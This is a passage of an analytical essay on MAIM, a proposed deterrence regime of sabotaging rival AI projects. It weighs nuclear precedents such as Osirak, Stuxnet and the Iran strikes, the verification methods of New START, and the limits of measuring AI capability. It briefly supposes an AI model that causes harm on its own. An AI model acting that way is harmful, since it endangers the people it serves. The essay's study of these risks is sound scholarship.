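The Soviet Union grew more worried about the Chinese bomb, and in August 1969, while Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on the border, it threatened action against China's nuclear forces. Burr and Richelson leave open whether it meant to follow through. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, writes that Soviet leaders seriously considered a strike. China had been a nuclear power for almost five years by then, so a strike could no longer have prevented it from getting the bomb. The threat probably helped persuade China to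 agree to border talks that autumn, but the nuclear programme continued. This suggests that a threat against a strategic programme can win concessions on other issues without stopping the programme.

### Attacks that went ahead

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. The earliest were Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. Most of the attacks took place in wars that had begun for other reasons. In the 1980s, for example, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr as part of a campaign against the whole Iranian economy. Peacetime attacks aimed only at a nuclear programme are rarer and closer to what MAIM threatens.

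The most studied case is Israel's destruction of Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, in June 1981. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. After the raid, Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that waiting would have led to another Holocaust. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Osirak was under international inspection, and according to the University of Southern California's Dornsife college, France had promised to shut the reactor down if it found signs of weapons work.

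Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluded from new Iraqi sources that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the work. Despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb a decade later, when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the programme.

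People who believe that Saddam would have sought a bomb anyway can argue that the slower route gained time. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence weakens that argument. In her Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), she explains that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain know-how, not to produce plutonium for weapons. The raid also moved the work from a reactor that inspectors visited to places they knew nothing about. Some Iraqi facilities survived American bombing in 1991 because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

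Israel's next attack, in September 2007, seems to have worked better. Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. It had first asked the United States to do it. President George W. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification. But few leaders condemned Israel after the strike, and Syria bulldozed what was left of the site. Nobody has shown that Syria built another reactor before civil war broke out in 2011, though an opinion piece, *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025), claims that the strike delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them.

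Braut-Hegghammer's brief offers a plausible explanation for the difference. A state at an early stage may find it too expensive to start again, and foreign suppliers may be reluctant to help. A state halfway along could either give up or rebuild. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. The United States and China both know how to build frontier AI, so by this reasoning an attack on either would be more likely to strengthen its resolve than to end its programme.

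Stuxnet, the precedent that MAIM's proponents give for covert sabotage, came to light in 2010. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility. Iran went on enriching uranium, so the attack caused a limited delay at most. But it did not lead to open war, which supports the proponents' claim that states can use the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder without losing control of events. The attack came without a warning or a demand, however, so Iran could not have avoided it by complying.

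The attacks of 2025 and 2026 were much larger. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Both countries attacked again in 2026, when Iran also struck data centres. *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, published four days after the first strikes, warned that they might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judged that the efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and to make Tehran negotiate its programme away "have not thus far succeeded". The attacks may still have caused a long delay, but the judgement suggests that two of the world's strongest air forces could not end the nuclear programme of a much weaker country that had no nuclear weapons.

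Israel's policy is also the closest precedent for a publicly declared MAIM threat. After the attack on Osirak, Begin announced that Israel would not allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction, which became known as the Begin Doctrine. Syria still built a reactor in secret. Iran spread its programme over many sites. Fuhrmann, writing before the recent attacks, listed six that an attacker would probably have to destroy, whereas Syria and Iraq had each relied on one main facility.

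Even in Israel, the doctrine has never required an attack in every case. *The Begin Doctrine*, a study by the Israeli research institute INSS, weighs the risks of sanctions and all-out war, and the chance that waiting will bring a better solution. For example, a hostile regime may fall, or outside powers may negotiate an end to the programme, as they did with Libya.

### What predicts an attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) looked for patterns across more cases in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. Their data set covers 1941 to 2000 and includes every case they could find of a state attacking another's nuclear facilities or seriously considering it. Fuhrmann's survey also describes about ten pairs of countries in which one seriously considered striking the other's programme but held back. India, for instance, planned several times in the 1980s to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant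 at Kahuta, and Indira Gandhi once approved a raid but called it off at the last minute.

The statistical analysis found that states were more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or to seriously consider it, if they had fought that country before, if its government was highly authoritarian, and if the two had conflicting foreign policy interests. The estimated coefficient for past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. It is fairly clear, then, that past fighting matters, but not how much. In 2020 another team reran the original code on the original data and got the same numbers. This rules out a calculation error, but it doesn't test whether the right cases were included.

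More surprisingly, fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to hold states back. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that governments will accept substantial costs if they think a particular country's bomb would be dangerous enough. This is somewhat at odds with Fuhrmann's own survey, in which the United States spared China and North Korea partly because of the military costs, and India spared Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation. The reason may be that the data set covers both attacks and plans. High costs might not stop a government from considering an attack but could still stop it from carrying one out, and an analysis that combines the two would miss that.

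The small number of cases makes any conclusion uncertain. In a 2011 brief, Braut-Hegghammer counted only three attacks aimed specifically at a nuclear programme, those in Norway, at Osirak and at al-Kibar in Syria. If only the attack on al-Kibar was a clear success, the observed success rate is one in three. Even if the three cases were random draws from the same kind of situation, that would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 and 91 per cent. The situations also differed, since the raids in Norway were part of a world war.

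Plans that were never carried out are even harder to count, because evidence of them depends on which archives are open. The first public documentation of Kennedy's interest in attacking China appeared in 1988, a quarter of a century later. That same year Bundy, who had been central to the discussions, dismissed them as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Documents released later showed that officials had drawn up contingency plans for air attacks. Soviet, Chinese or Israeli files may contain evidence of more such cases.

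Successful deterrence leaves even less evidence. A government that decides not to start a nuclear programme because it fears an attack has no reason to say so, and historians may never find out. Most known cases come from countries that went ahead despite the danger, so they probably make threats look less effective than they are.

### Deterrence or a doctrine of prevention

With those limits in mind, the first two tests give a fairly consistent picture.

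| Case | Had the forbidden act begun? | Could restraint have averted the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Yes | The United States did not attack, and never offered safety in exchange for stopping |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Yes | The United States did not attack, and China would have had to give up the bomb |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | China already had the bomb | Probably, by agreeing to talk about the border |
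| Osirak, 1981 | Disputed | Accepting inspections did not avert it |
| Syria, 2007 | Yes | Israel gave no specific warning |
| Stuxnet | Yes | The saboteurs gave no warning |
| Iran, 2025 | Iran was enriching uranium but had no bomb | Negotiating did not avert it |

None of these attacks looks much like deterrence, because in almost every case the programme was already under way and most attackers gave the target state no clear way to comply. Osirak counts especially strongly against MAIM's claim that states can protect their projects from sabotage by opening them to inspection. Iraq had accepted inspections, but this did not protect the reactor because Israel had little faith in the inspectors.

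Prevention also conflicts with deterrence, because a preventive attack works best as a surprise and a deterrent threat has to be public. In September 1964 William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior State Department official, suggested that the secretary of state hint in a speech at action against China's nuclear sites. Robert Johnson objected that a warning could help China foil an attack and would give it a justification for its weapons programme. A government that announces its ladder of responses, as recommended under MAIM, runs both risks.

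Mazarr therefore has good reason to describe MAIM as a threat of preventive war. He thinks it would also miss the most likely dangers, which he expects to arrive one at a time: a terrorist trying to make a pathogen, a cyberattack strengthened by AI, or a model that causes harm on its own. Attacking another country's data centres would do little about any of these.

His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, includes promises of restraint and protection of AI industries. He also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's progress, keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind, and prepare the whole of society for misuse and accidents. He points out that neither country is behaving as if a decisive moment were near. American officials assume that they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use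 matters as much as having the best model. He concedes that this could change if a single clear threshold came into view. His strategy would then be less useful, and heavy investment by both countries could bring that moment closer.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the incentive to sabotage would exist without MAIM, since intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks against them, even when little is at stake. They present MAIM as a way to bring order to this "unstructured preemption". They also reject the charge of aggression, arguing that the bid for total dominance is coercive and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They expect international norms to adjust, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

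The historical cases support their point about incentives. Kennedy, Indira Gandhi and the Soviet leaders of 1969 all considered attacking a rival's programme without needing a published doctrine to prompt them. But they all held back, so a strong incentive to attack does not make attack the default. The United States held back in 1964 partly because it could still decide that a Chinese bomb was tolerable. That would have been harder for a government publicly committed to preventing the bomb, because backing down would have damaged its credibility.

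Hendrycks and Khoja, like Delaney, think that a threat can work without a precise line. No rival seems willing to test how destructive a cyberattack on the United States would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and laws work despite imprecise words such as "reasonable". If talking fails, they suggest, a state would learn from early and limited sabotage that it had crossed a line. But it may draw a different lesson, as Iraq did when it took the raid on Osirak as a reason to start a serious weapons programme.

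The best argument for MAIM is that threats can lead to agreements. Its proponents say rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it. The North Korean crisis of 1994 gives this some support. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, later said that the United States had been prepared to risk a war to stop the nuclear programme. The crisis ended with the Agreed Framework, which restrained North Korea for several years. The agreement later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, but MAIM is also meant only to buy a few years. The threat of force may have helped in 1994 because the United States had not yet attacked and had something to offer in return.

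### The closer nuclear parallel

Counter-proliferation, the effort to stop other countries from getting the bomb, is a much closer parallel to MAIM than MAD is. In both, a state threatens an unfinished project and would gain from carrying out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja's own comparison with Iran supports this parallel. Associating the proposal with MAD makes it sound more stable than its real precedents were.

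Most of that history, however, is a poor match for a confrontation between the United States and China, because Israel and the United States attacked weaker states that could not respond with nuclear weapons. Strikes on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state are almost unknown. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but none came close. The best precedents are the great-power cases from 1945 to 1969, in which governments debated and sometimes planned attacks but did not carry them out. An American or Chinese threat against a smaller country's AI project would be more like Israel's threat to Iraq, and more credible than a threat against each other.

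Leaders may not show the same restraint if they see superintelligence as more dangerous than the bomb. American officials could accept a nuclear-armed China once they had decided it would be cautious, and they had their own arsenal to deter it. Neither would reassure them much if they believed a rival's AI would leave them defenceless. Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that states were willing to accept serious consequences for attacking nuclear programmes would then be more relevant than the cases of restraint.

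Their results also suggest that, if the pattern carried over to AI, an American attack on a Chinese project may be more likely than the reverse, although much of the debate about MAIM is about China sabotaging an American project. The two countries fought each other in Korea, and that past conflict could make either of them more willing to attack. But authoritarian states have been the usual targets, and according to Fuhrmann every strike on a country without nuclear weapons was against a non-democracy. A greater risk of an American attack would also fit Burdette and Demelash's view that keeping a monopoly is the likelier motive for a preventive war.

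## Measurement: counting warheads and gauging AI capability

The nuclear powers eventually learned to count each other's weapons well, but they were much worse at predicting what a rival would build next. American analysts misjudged the date of China's first bomb because they expected it to use plutonium, and China used uranium. A government that threatened a rival's AI project would need to avoid that kind of mistake, because it would have to know how capable the project was and how soon it would become dangerous.

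### How New START counted weapons

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, came into force in February 2011. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, it allowed each country

- 1,550 deployed warheads,
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and
- 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not.

The limit of 800 kept either side from storing large numbers of spare launchers that it could quickly arm.

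The two countries first had to agree on what to count. Each missile counted as the number of warheads it actually carried. Each bomber counted as one warhead, though it could carry 16 to 20. Both countries normally kept their bombers' weapons in storage, so inspectors would have found none on board. The rule was arbitrary, but it treated both sides alike, and bombers are easy to count.

The United States and Russia did much of the checking by satellite, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* notes that each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Every new missile had its own identifying mark. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so that American satellites could look for it. By the time of the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), the two countries had exchanged over 2,300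 notifications.

Satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile, so the treaty also gave each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted. The hosts could put covers over the warheads, which hid the design but not the number.

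Inspecting only ten missiles a year can expose serious cheating. Suppose a country secretly overloaded one missile in ten, and inspectors chose which missiles to check at random. They would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one overloaded missile in one year, and an 88 per cent chance in two. If the country overloaded only one missile in a hundred, the chance in one year would be about 10 per cent, but cheating on that scale would hardly change the nuclear balance.

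Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 and stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but it could not confirm that Russia had stayed within 1,550 warheads. It thought Russia might have gone over by a small number for part of the year. The United States reached this judgement without on-site inspections, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *The Aftermath* (2026). Fifty extra warheads would have exceeded the limit by about three per cent, which makes little difference between countries that can already destroy each other.

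That precision will probably fade as the last exchanged data age. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two arsenals could nearly double if both countries fully loaded their missiles and bombers. Extra warheads on existing missiles are hard to see from space. On 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement laid out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

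### Two failures of intelligence

From July 1948, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953. According to an internal CIA history, the agency last repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The National Security Archive attributes the error partly to tight Soviet security and partly to analysts who were preoccupied with Soviet intentions and neglected the nuclear programme.

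The explosion itself was much easier to detect. American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, and on 9 September the CIA director told President Truman of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific, in a report later published by the National Security Archive. Even then, according to Rehman's essay for the Modern War Institute, some senior officials did not believe, or did not want to believe, that the American monopoly was over, and accepted it only after seeing further evidence.

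A few years later, American analysts made the opposite mistake. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and weeks later it launched Sputnik. American intelligence concluded that the missile programme had an extremely high priority. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (May 1961) lists the forecasts that different services had made the year before for the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles.

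| Forecaster | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a September 1961 estimate published by the Office of the Historian, put the actual number of launchers at 10 to 25. The CIA's forecast had been 6 to 15 times that number, and even the lowest forecast was at least double it. A later estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first intercontinental missile at only four launchers. It put the whole force in mid-1964 at 205 to 235 launchers, little more than half of what the CIA had predicted for mid-1963.

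Americans called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap. A study released by the CIA (1975) says the real problem was an information gap, which spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed in late 1961. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) accepts that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but says they did not cause it. It partly blames the impression that the Soviet launches of 1957 made on analysts, politicians and the public, who inferred a large force from a few tests.

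In both cases, the analysts forecast poorly and did much better once there was something to detect. That is a bad sign for MAIM, which depends on forecasts because a saboteur has to judge a project before it is finished. Under Brodie's kind of deterrence, a government can wait until an attack has happened.

### What outsiders can measure in AI

In her chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps says that nuclear systems were "hardware-bound, visible, and countable". She argues that much of the important progress in AI is in datasets, private code and private computing clusters. Outsiders can try to measure what goes into a model or test what comes out.

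Training compute is the most useful input to know. Companies that keep their models closed often don't publish it, so outsiders have to estimate it, which they can do only if they have figures for the number of chips, how long they ran and how efficiently the company used them. If each of those figures could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 3.4.

Testing a model avoids this problem but has others. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The test therefore can't reliably distinguish a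 16-hour horizon from a 64-hour one. If horizons double every four months, that is a difference of eight months' progress.

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its task and manages its memory while it works. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The foundation considers the lower score the fair one for comparing models. A foreign government that wants to know what the model can do should care at least as much about the higher score. If its spies stole the model without the harness, its own tests might badly underestimate what the rival can do with the model.

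Tests also go out of date quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored about half a per cent. Within six months, results on the more generous harness were almost perfect. A test is of little use for comparing two models if both fail or both pass nearly everything.

These problems make it hard to say how far one country is behind another. In September 2026 Claude Opus 5.5, an American model, led the Intelligence Index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis with a score of 58. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. Converting this gap into months would require knowing when the leading American model scored 46 on the same version of the index. Even a reliable figure would cover only the models that companies had released. Suppose the published lag were six months and each country might be hiding up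 to six months of further progress. The true lag could then be anywhere from zero to a year. If capability doubles every four months, a one-year lead is an eightfold advantage.

Even so, released models are the easy case. Nobody can run a public test on a model that a government is building in secret.

### Why a red line is hard to draw

Rehman doubts that AI will have an equivalent of the paper filters of 1949. He expects neither side to have good enough intelligence to tell when a rival has reached superintelligence, or when AI has properly begun to improve itself. People may recognise the threshold only gradually, particularly if the system doesn't resemble human intelligence. Officials doubted the evidence from radioactive dust in 1949, and they would find disputed test scores even easier to doubt.

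Governments can set a red line on a continuous measure such as AI capability, just as they set speed limits, but they have no equivalent of a speedometer to show when a rival has crossed it. Suppose AI capability doubles every four months, and outsiders can measure it only to within a factor of two. They could believe a rival had crossed the line up to four months before it did, or miss the crossing for up to four months afterwards. If AI took over AI research and the doubling time fell to one month, the same measurement error would amount to at most one month either way, but governments would also have far less time to decide what to do.

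Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two kinds of error that states could make under MAIM. In a false positive, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. In a false negative, American spies might miss a powerful new model design, allowing China to reach superintelligence unopposed.

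False alarms could be common even if analysts are good. Suppose a government watches 1,000 large AI projects, of which 20 are real bids for dominance. Its analysts recognise 90 per cent of the real bids and raise a false alarm over 10 per cent of the harmless projects. They would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in six would be correct.

Whether the government should act on such an alarm depends on how much it would lose by carrying out the sabotage. In the earlier example of a stable equilibrium, sabotaging a race brought the rival a loss of 20 but reduced its other losses by an average of 60. If sabotaging a harmless project gains nothing, the rival should attack only when it is more than one-third sure that the race is real. But if the loss from sabotage were 5, it should attack when it is more than about eight per cent sure. It would then act on every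 alarm and be wrong more than five times out of six. The deniable steps at the bottom of the MAIM ladder are supposed to make the strategy safer, but because they bring a government only small losses, it would take them on the weakest evidence.

Arnold also describes how mutual fear could escalate. A government that thinks its rival may attack on suspicion has a reason to attack first, and the rival knows this. He thinks China can currently gauge American AI capability more easily than the United States can gauge China's, because security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese companies work closely with their government. However, many Chinese companies publish their models, which American analysts can study.

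Better spying would reduce errors in gauging a rival's AI progress, but it is hard to separate from stealing the rival's methods. New START's inspectors could count covered warheads without learning how they worked. To predict what an AI training run will produce, an inspector would probably have to learn something about the method, which is what the developer most wants to keep secret.

### Large sites and compute as substitutes

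MAIM's supporters can reply that governments don't need to measure intelligence directly, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that nobody can hide. Kreps suggests tracking compute, auditing hardware and monitoring a site's pattern of energy use, all of which could provide evidence without intrusive inspection. New START offers some support for using a crude substitute, since its rule for counting bombers worked even though it poorly measured what they could carry. Two governments could likewise agree to forbid any training run above a certain amount of compute.

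A bomber's capacity stays roughly the same, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. A compute limit would have to fall with it, and more and more projects would be large enough to exceed it. New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads stayed the same throughout the treaty's life, but governments would have to renegotiate a compute limit regularly and agree each time on how much more efficient AI had become.

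DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, is usually cited as evidence that compute is a misleading measure of AI capability. The Chinese company built it for much less than American companies were spending on their best models, which it attributed partly to better algorithms. Arnold quotes a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. He concludes that governments should watch algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data as closely as chips, data centres and compute, and should also follow talent and energy.

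R1 narrowed the American lead without putting China ahead, so it shows that compute is a poor guide to how far behind a follower is. MAIM is mainly meant to prevent a country from leaping far ahead, and R1 is weaker evidence on whether a country could do that without an unusually large amount of compute. More worryingly, other governments found out about R1 because DeepSeek published it. If DeepSeek had kept the model secret, foreign analysts who were watching only chips and buildings might have gone on underestimating the company.

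Seeing a data centre also reveals little about what is happening inside it. One that is training a new model can look much like one that is answering customers' questions, and civilian work is even harder to distinguish from military work. A very large site is a good reason to ask questions, but on its own it is weak evidence of a bid for dominance.

Another option is to watch what armed forces do with AI. Perry World House argues that the pace of change in AI matters less for reducing nuclear risks than how fast militaries can absorb it, and that they absorb it slowly. New training, units and doctrine are also easier to notice than new code. Tracking military adoption is a sensible way to gauge the threat from AI as an ordinary military technology, but it would give little warning of a system that made its owner dominant before the army had learned to use it.

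### Whether ambiguity is the main danger

Kreps argues for a fast, open race because she thinks states have more to fear from not knowing what rivals can do than from the capabilities themselves. She relies on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. When states can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones, they assume the worst. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves plenty of time for similar crises.

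By "open", Kreps requires only that governments and competitors can see test results, the scale of training and some information about each model. Companies would not have to publish their code. She also hopes that AGI would help by simulating how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, giving rivals similar expectations. This could only work once AGI existed, and only if governments trusted the simulations. Kreps recognises that they might trust them too much and treat a flawed forecast as neutral truth.

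The missile gap supports her view, since Americans feared a Soviet lead that did not exist, and better information removed the fear. But information can also reveal a real danger, so it may do harm when leaders are not already frightened. In the earlier bargaining example, a declining state attacked if it thought the chance that its power would collapse was above one in six. A state that puts the chance at one in ten will hold back, but if it could learn the truth, it would attack in the one case in ten where the collapse was real. A state that puts the chance at one in two is frightened enough to attack anyway, so learning the truth would halve the chance of war.

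Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security. The collection's editors add that competition may make rivals less willing to be open, in which case Kreps's fast race would not be transparent.

MAIM would strengthen that reluctance. Under MAD, a country benefits if its rival knows that it can retaliate, so it has a reason to reveal at least the existence of its submarines and missiles. Under MAIM, the country closest to superintelligence is the most likely target, so it has a reason to appear less advanced than it is. Arnold expects states to spread false information to do this. Soviet secrecy in the late 1950s hid a small force, and the truth was reassuring when it came out. A country that hid its AI progress to avoid sabotage would be hiding a lead, and discovering that lead would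 give its rival more reason to attack.

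## Statistical studies and observed conduct: the stability–instability paradox

Even if rivals could measure each other's AI well enough to deter a bid for superintelligence, they might go on fighting over lesser issues. The United States and the Soviet Union never openly went to war with each other, but they backed opposite sides in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. According to the stability–instability paradox, stability at the level of all-out nuclear war makes smaller conflicts like these more likely. If AI deterrence worked the same way, deterring bids for superintelligence would make smaller conflicts between rivals more likely.

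### How the paradox works

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, set out the idea in 1965, and Robert Jervis later developed it. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, traces it to the defence of western Europe in the 1950s. In 1955 NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions there, while the Soviet Union had nearly 30 in eastern Europe and at least 60 more behind them. The United States tried to make up the difference by threatening to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. As the Soviet arsenal grew, that threat became harder to believe:

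1. Each superpower can destroy the other, so neither will start a nuclear war over anything less than its own survival.
2. An American president will therefore not risk American cities to save France or Germany.
3. Soviet leaders know this, so they do not expect a nuclear response to an invasion.
4. Their army is the stronger one, so they can invade and expect to win.

The United States responded by deliberately making nuclear war more likely. It stationed troops in Europe as a trip wire, put short-range nuclear weapons where an invader would have to attack them, and planned limited nuclear strikes that a president might actually order. Kapur thinks these measures worked, which would explain why the invasion never came. But this explanation makes the paradox difficult to refute, because its supporters can attribute any peace to the precautions.

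Jervis himself came to doubt that nuclear stability encourages smaller wars, because an attacker can never be sure that a war will stay limited. Even a slight risk of nuclear war could outweigh anything a limited invasion might gain. On this view, fear of escalation restrains small conflicts as well as large ones, and the paradox applies only where leaders are very confident that they can stop before a conflict turns nuclear.

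Later work has not settled the matter. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) supports Snyder with a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly lowers the chance of a conventional war. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that chances to coerce a nuclear power by conventional means should be rare, because an attacker must hold back some of its forces to stay below the nuclear threshold, which makes winning harder. Cold War governments did not rely on such restraint. According to *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, both alliances spent enormous sums every year preparing for a conventional assault.

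### What the statistics can show

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tested the paradox on data on all pairs of countries over time. He found that the odds of war were much lower when both countries had nuclear weapons, but that such pairs took more risks in minor disputes, which seemed to support both halves of the paradox. When only one country had nuclear weapons, disputes and wars were both more likely.

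Bell and Miller (2013) reran Rauchhaus's analysis with his data and code and found a computational error that had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. Their article, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, says earlier work implied that nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, sets out the raw counts from Rauchhaus's data, which offer little support for such a number.

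| Pairs of countries | Observations | Wars | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have nuclear weapons | 805 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | 454,814 | 62 | About 1 in 7,300 |

If nuclear weapons made no difference and every pair went to war at the ordinary rate, 805 observations would contain about 0.11 wars on average, with a 90 per cent chance of containing none. A rate 2.7 million times lower would mean one war in about 20 billion observations, and 805 observations are far too few to establish a rate that low.

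The ordinary rate is a poor standard, though, because most pairs of countries have nothing to fight about. Suppose that, without nuclear weapons, the nuclear pairs would have gone to war 25 times as often as the average pair. We would then expect 2.7 wars, and the chance of seeing none would be only about six per cent. The evidence for a nuclear peace therefore depends heavily on how often we think these countries would otherwise have fought, and we can't learn that from the data.

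The result also depends heavily on whether the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan counts as a war. It killed more than 1,000 soldiers, which meets the usual definition. Counting it would raise the number of wars between pairs of nuclear-armed states from zero to one and make their rate of war about nine times the ordinary rate.

The choice of statistical correction can reverse the estimated effect of nuclear weapons on war. When one group has no wars, the standard method produces an infinite estimate, so researchers use a correction. A common one amounts, in the simplest case, to adding half an observation to every cell of the table. Nuclear pairs then have half a war in 806 observations, about 4.5 times the rate for everyone else (Beiser-McGrath's rounded figures give six times). This creates apparent evidence that nuclear weapons cause war, even though the nuclear pairs in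 the data fought none. Beiser-McGrath recommends an alternative that cannot flip the sign, but it also assumes something about which effects are plausible. Bell and Miller used a correction of the first type, so their finding of no significant effect on war deserves some caution as well.

Bell and Miller's result on small conflicts is more informative, because there are more small conflicts to study. They found that nuclear pairs did not fight more at low levels than other pairs, after accounting for how much the two countries had fought before both had the bomb. Countries with dangerous enemies have more reason to build nuclear weapons, so some of the violence that Rauchhaus linked to the weapons may have come from the enmity.

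They did find more low-level conflict when only one side had nuclear weapons, and think this is because new nuclear powers widen their interests and quarrel with countries they had never fought. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalysed their data and found this effect less robust than they had claimed. It found more reliable evidence that other states are less likely to start a conflict with a nuclear power. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, studied international crises from 1945 to 2000 and similarly found that opponents of nuclear states hold back from violence, although nuclear weapons have little effect on how often crises occur.

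Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, object that all such comparisons include far too many irrelevant countries. Rauchhaus's method gives Botswana and Costa Rica the same weight as India and Pakistan. Of the 44 nuclear pairs in Bailo and Goldsmith's data, 25 had no conflict, and many of these, such as Britain and France, are allies. They therefore studied three rivalries separately, using synthetic control. For each rivalry, they combined other pairs of countries, weighted so that the combination had a similar record of conflict before both rivals had nuclear weapons. They used this combination to estimate what the rivals would have done without nuclear weapons. For India and Pakistan, it was mainly Egypt and Israel (57 per cent) and Greece and Turkey (32 per cent).

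| Rivalry | Year both were nuclear | Conflict afterwards, compared with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Clearly higher |
| China and India | 1988 | About the same, close to zero |
| North Korea and the United States | 2006 | Lower |

Only one of the three rivalries fits the paradox, and the American–North Korean comparison covers just four years. The rivalry that fits, between India and Pakistan, has two problems as evidence. First, the conflict score gives every war with at least 1,000 deaths the same mark for fatalities, so the five-year average around Kargil is higher than the one around the much bloodier war of 1971. Second, the Kashmir insurgency, which Kapur describes as a reaction to decades of Indian misrule, broke out in the late 1980s, just before Pakistan got the bomb. It could account for much of the rise in conflict after 1990.

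### India and Pakistan from Kargil to May 2025

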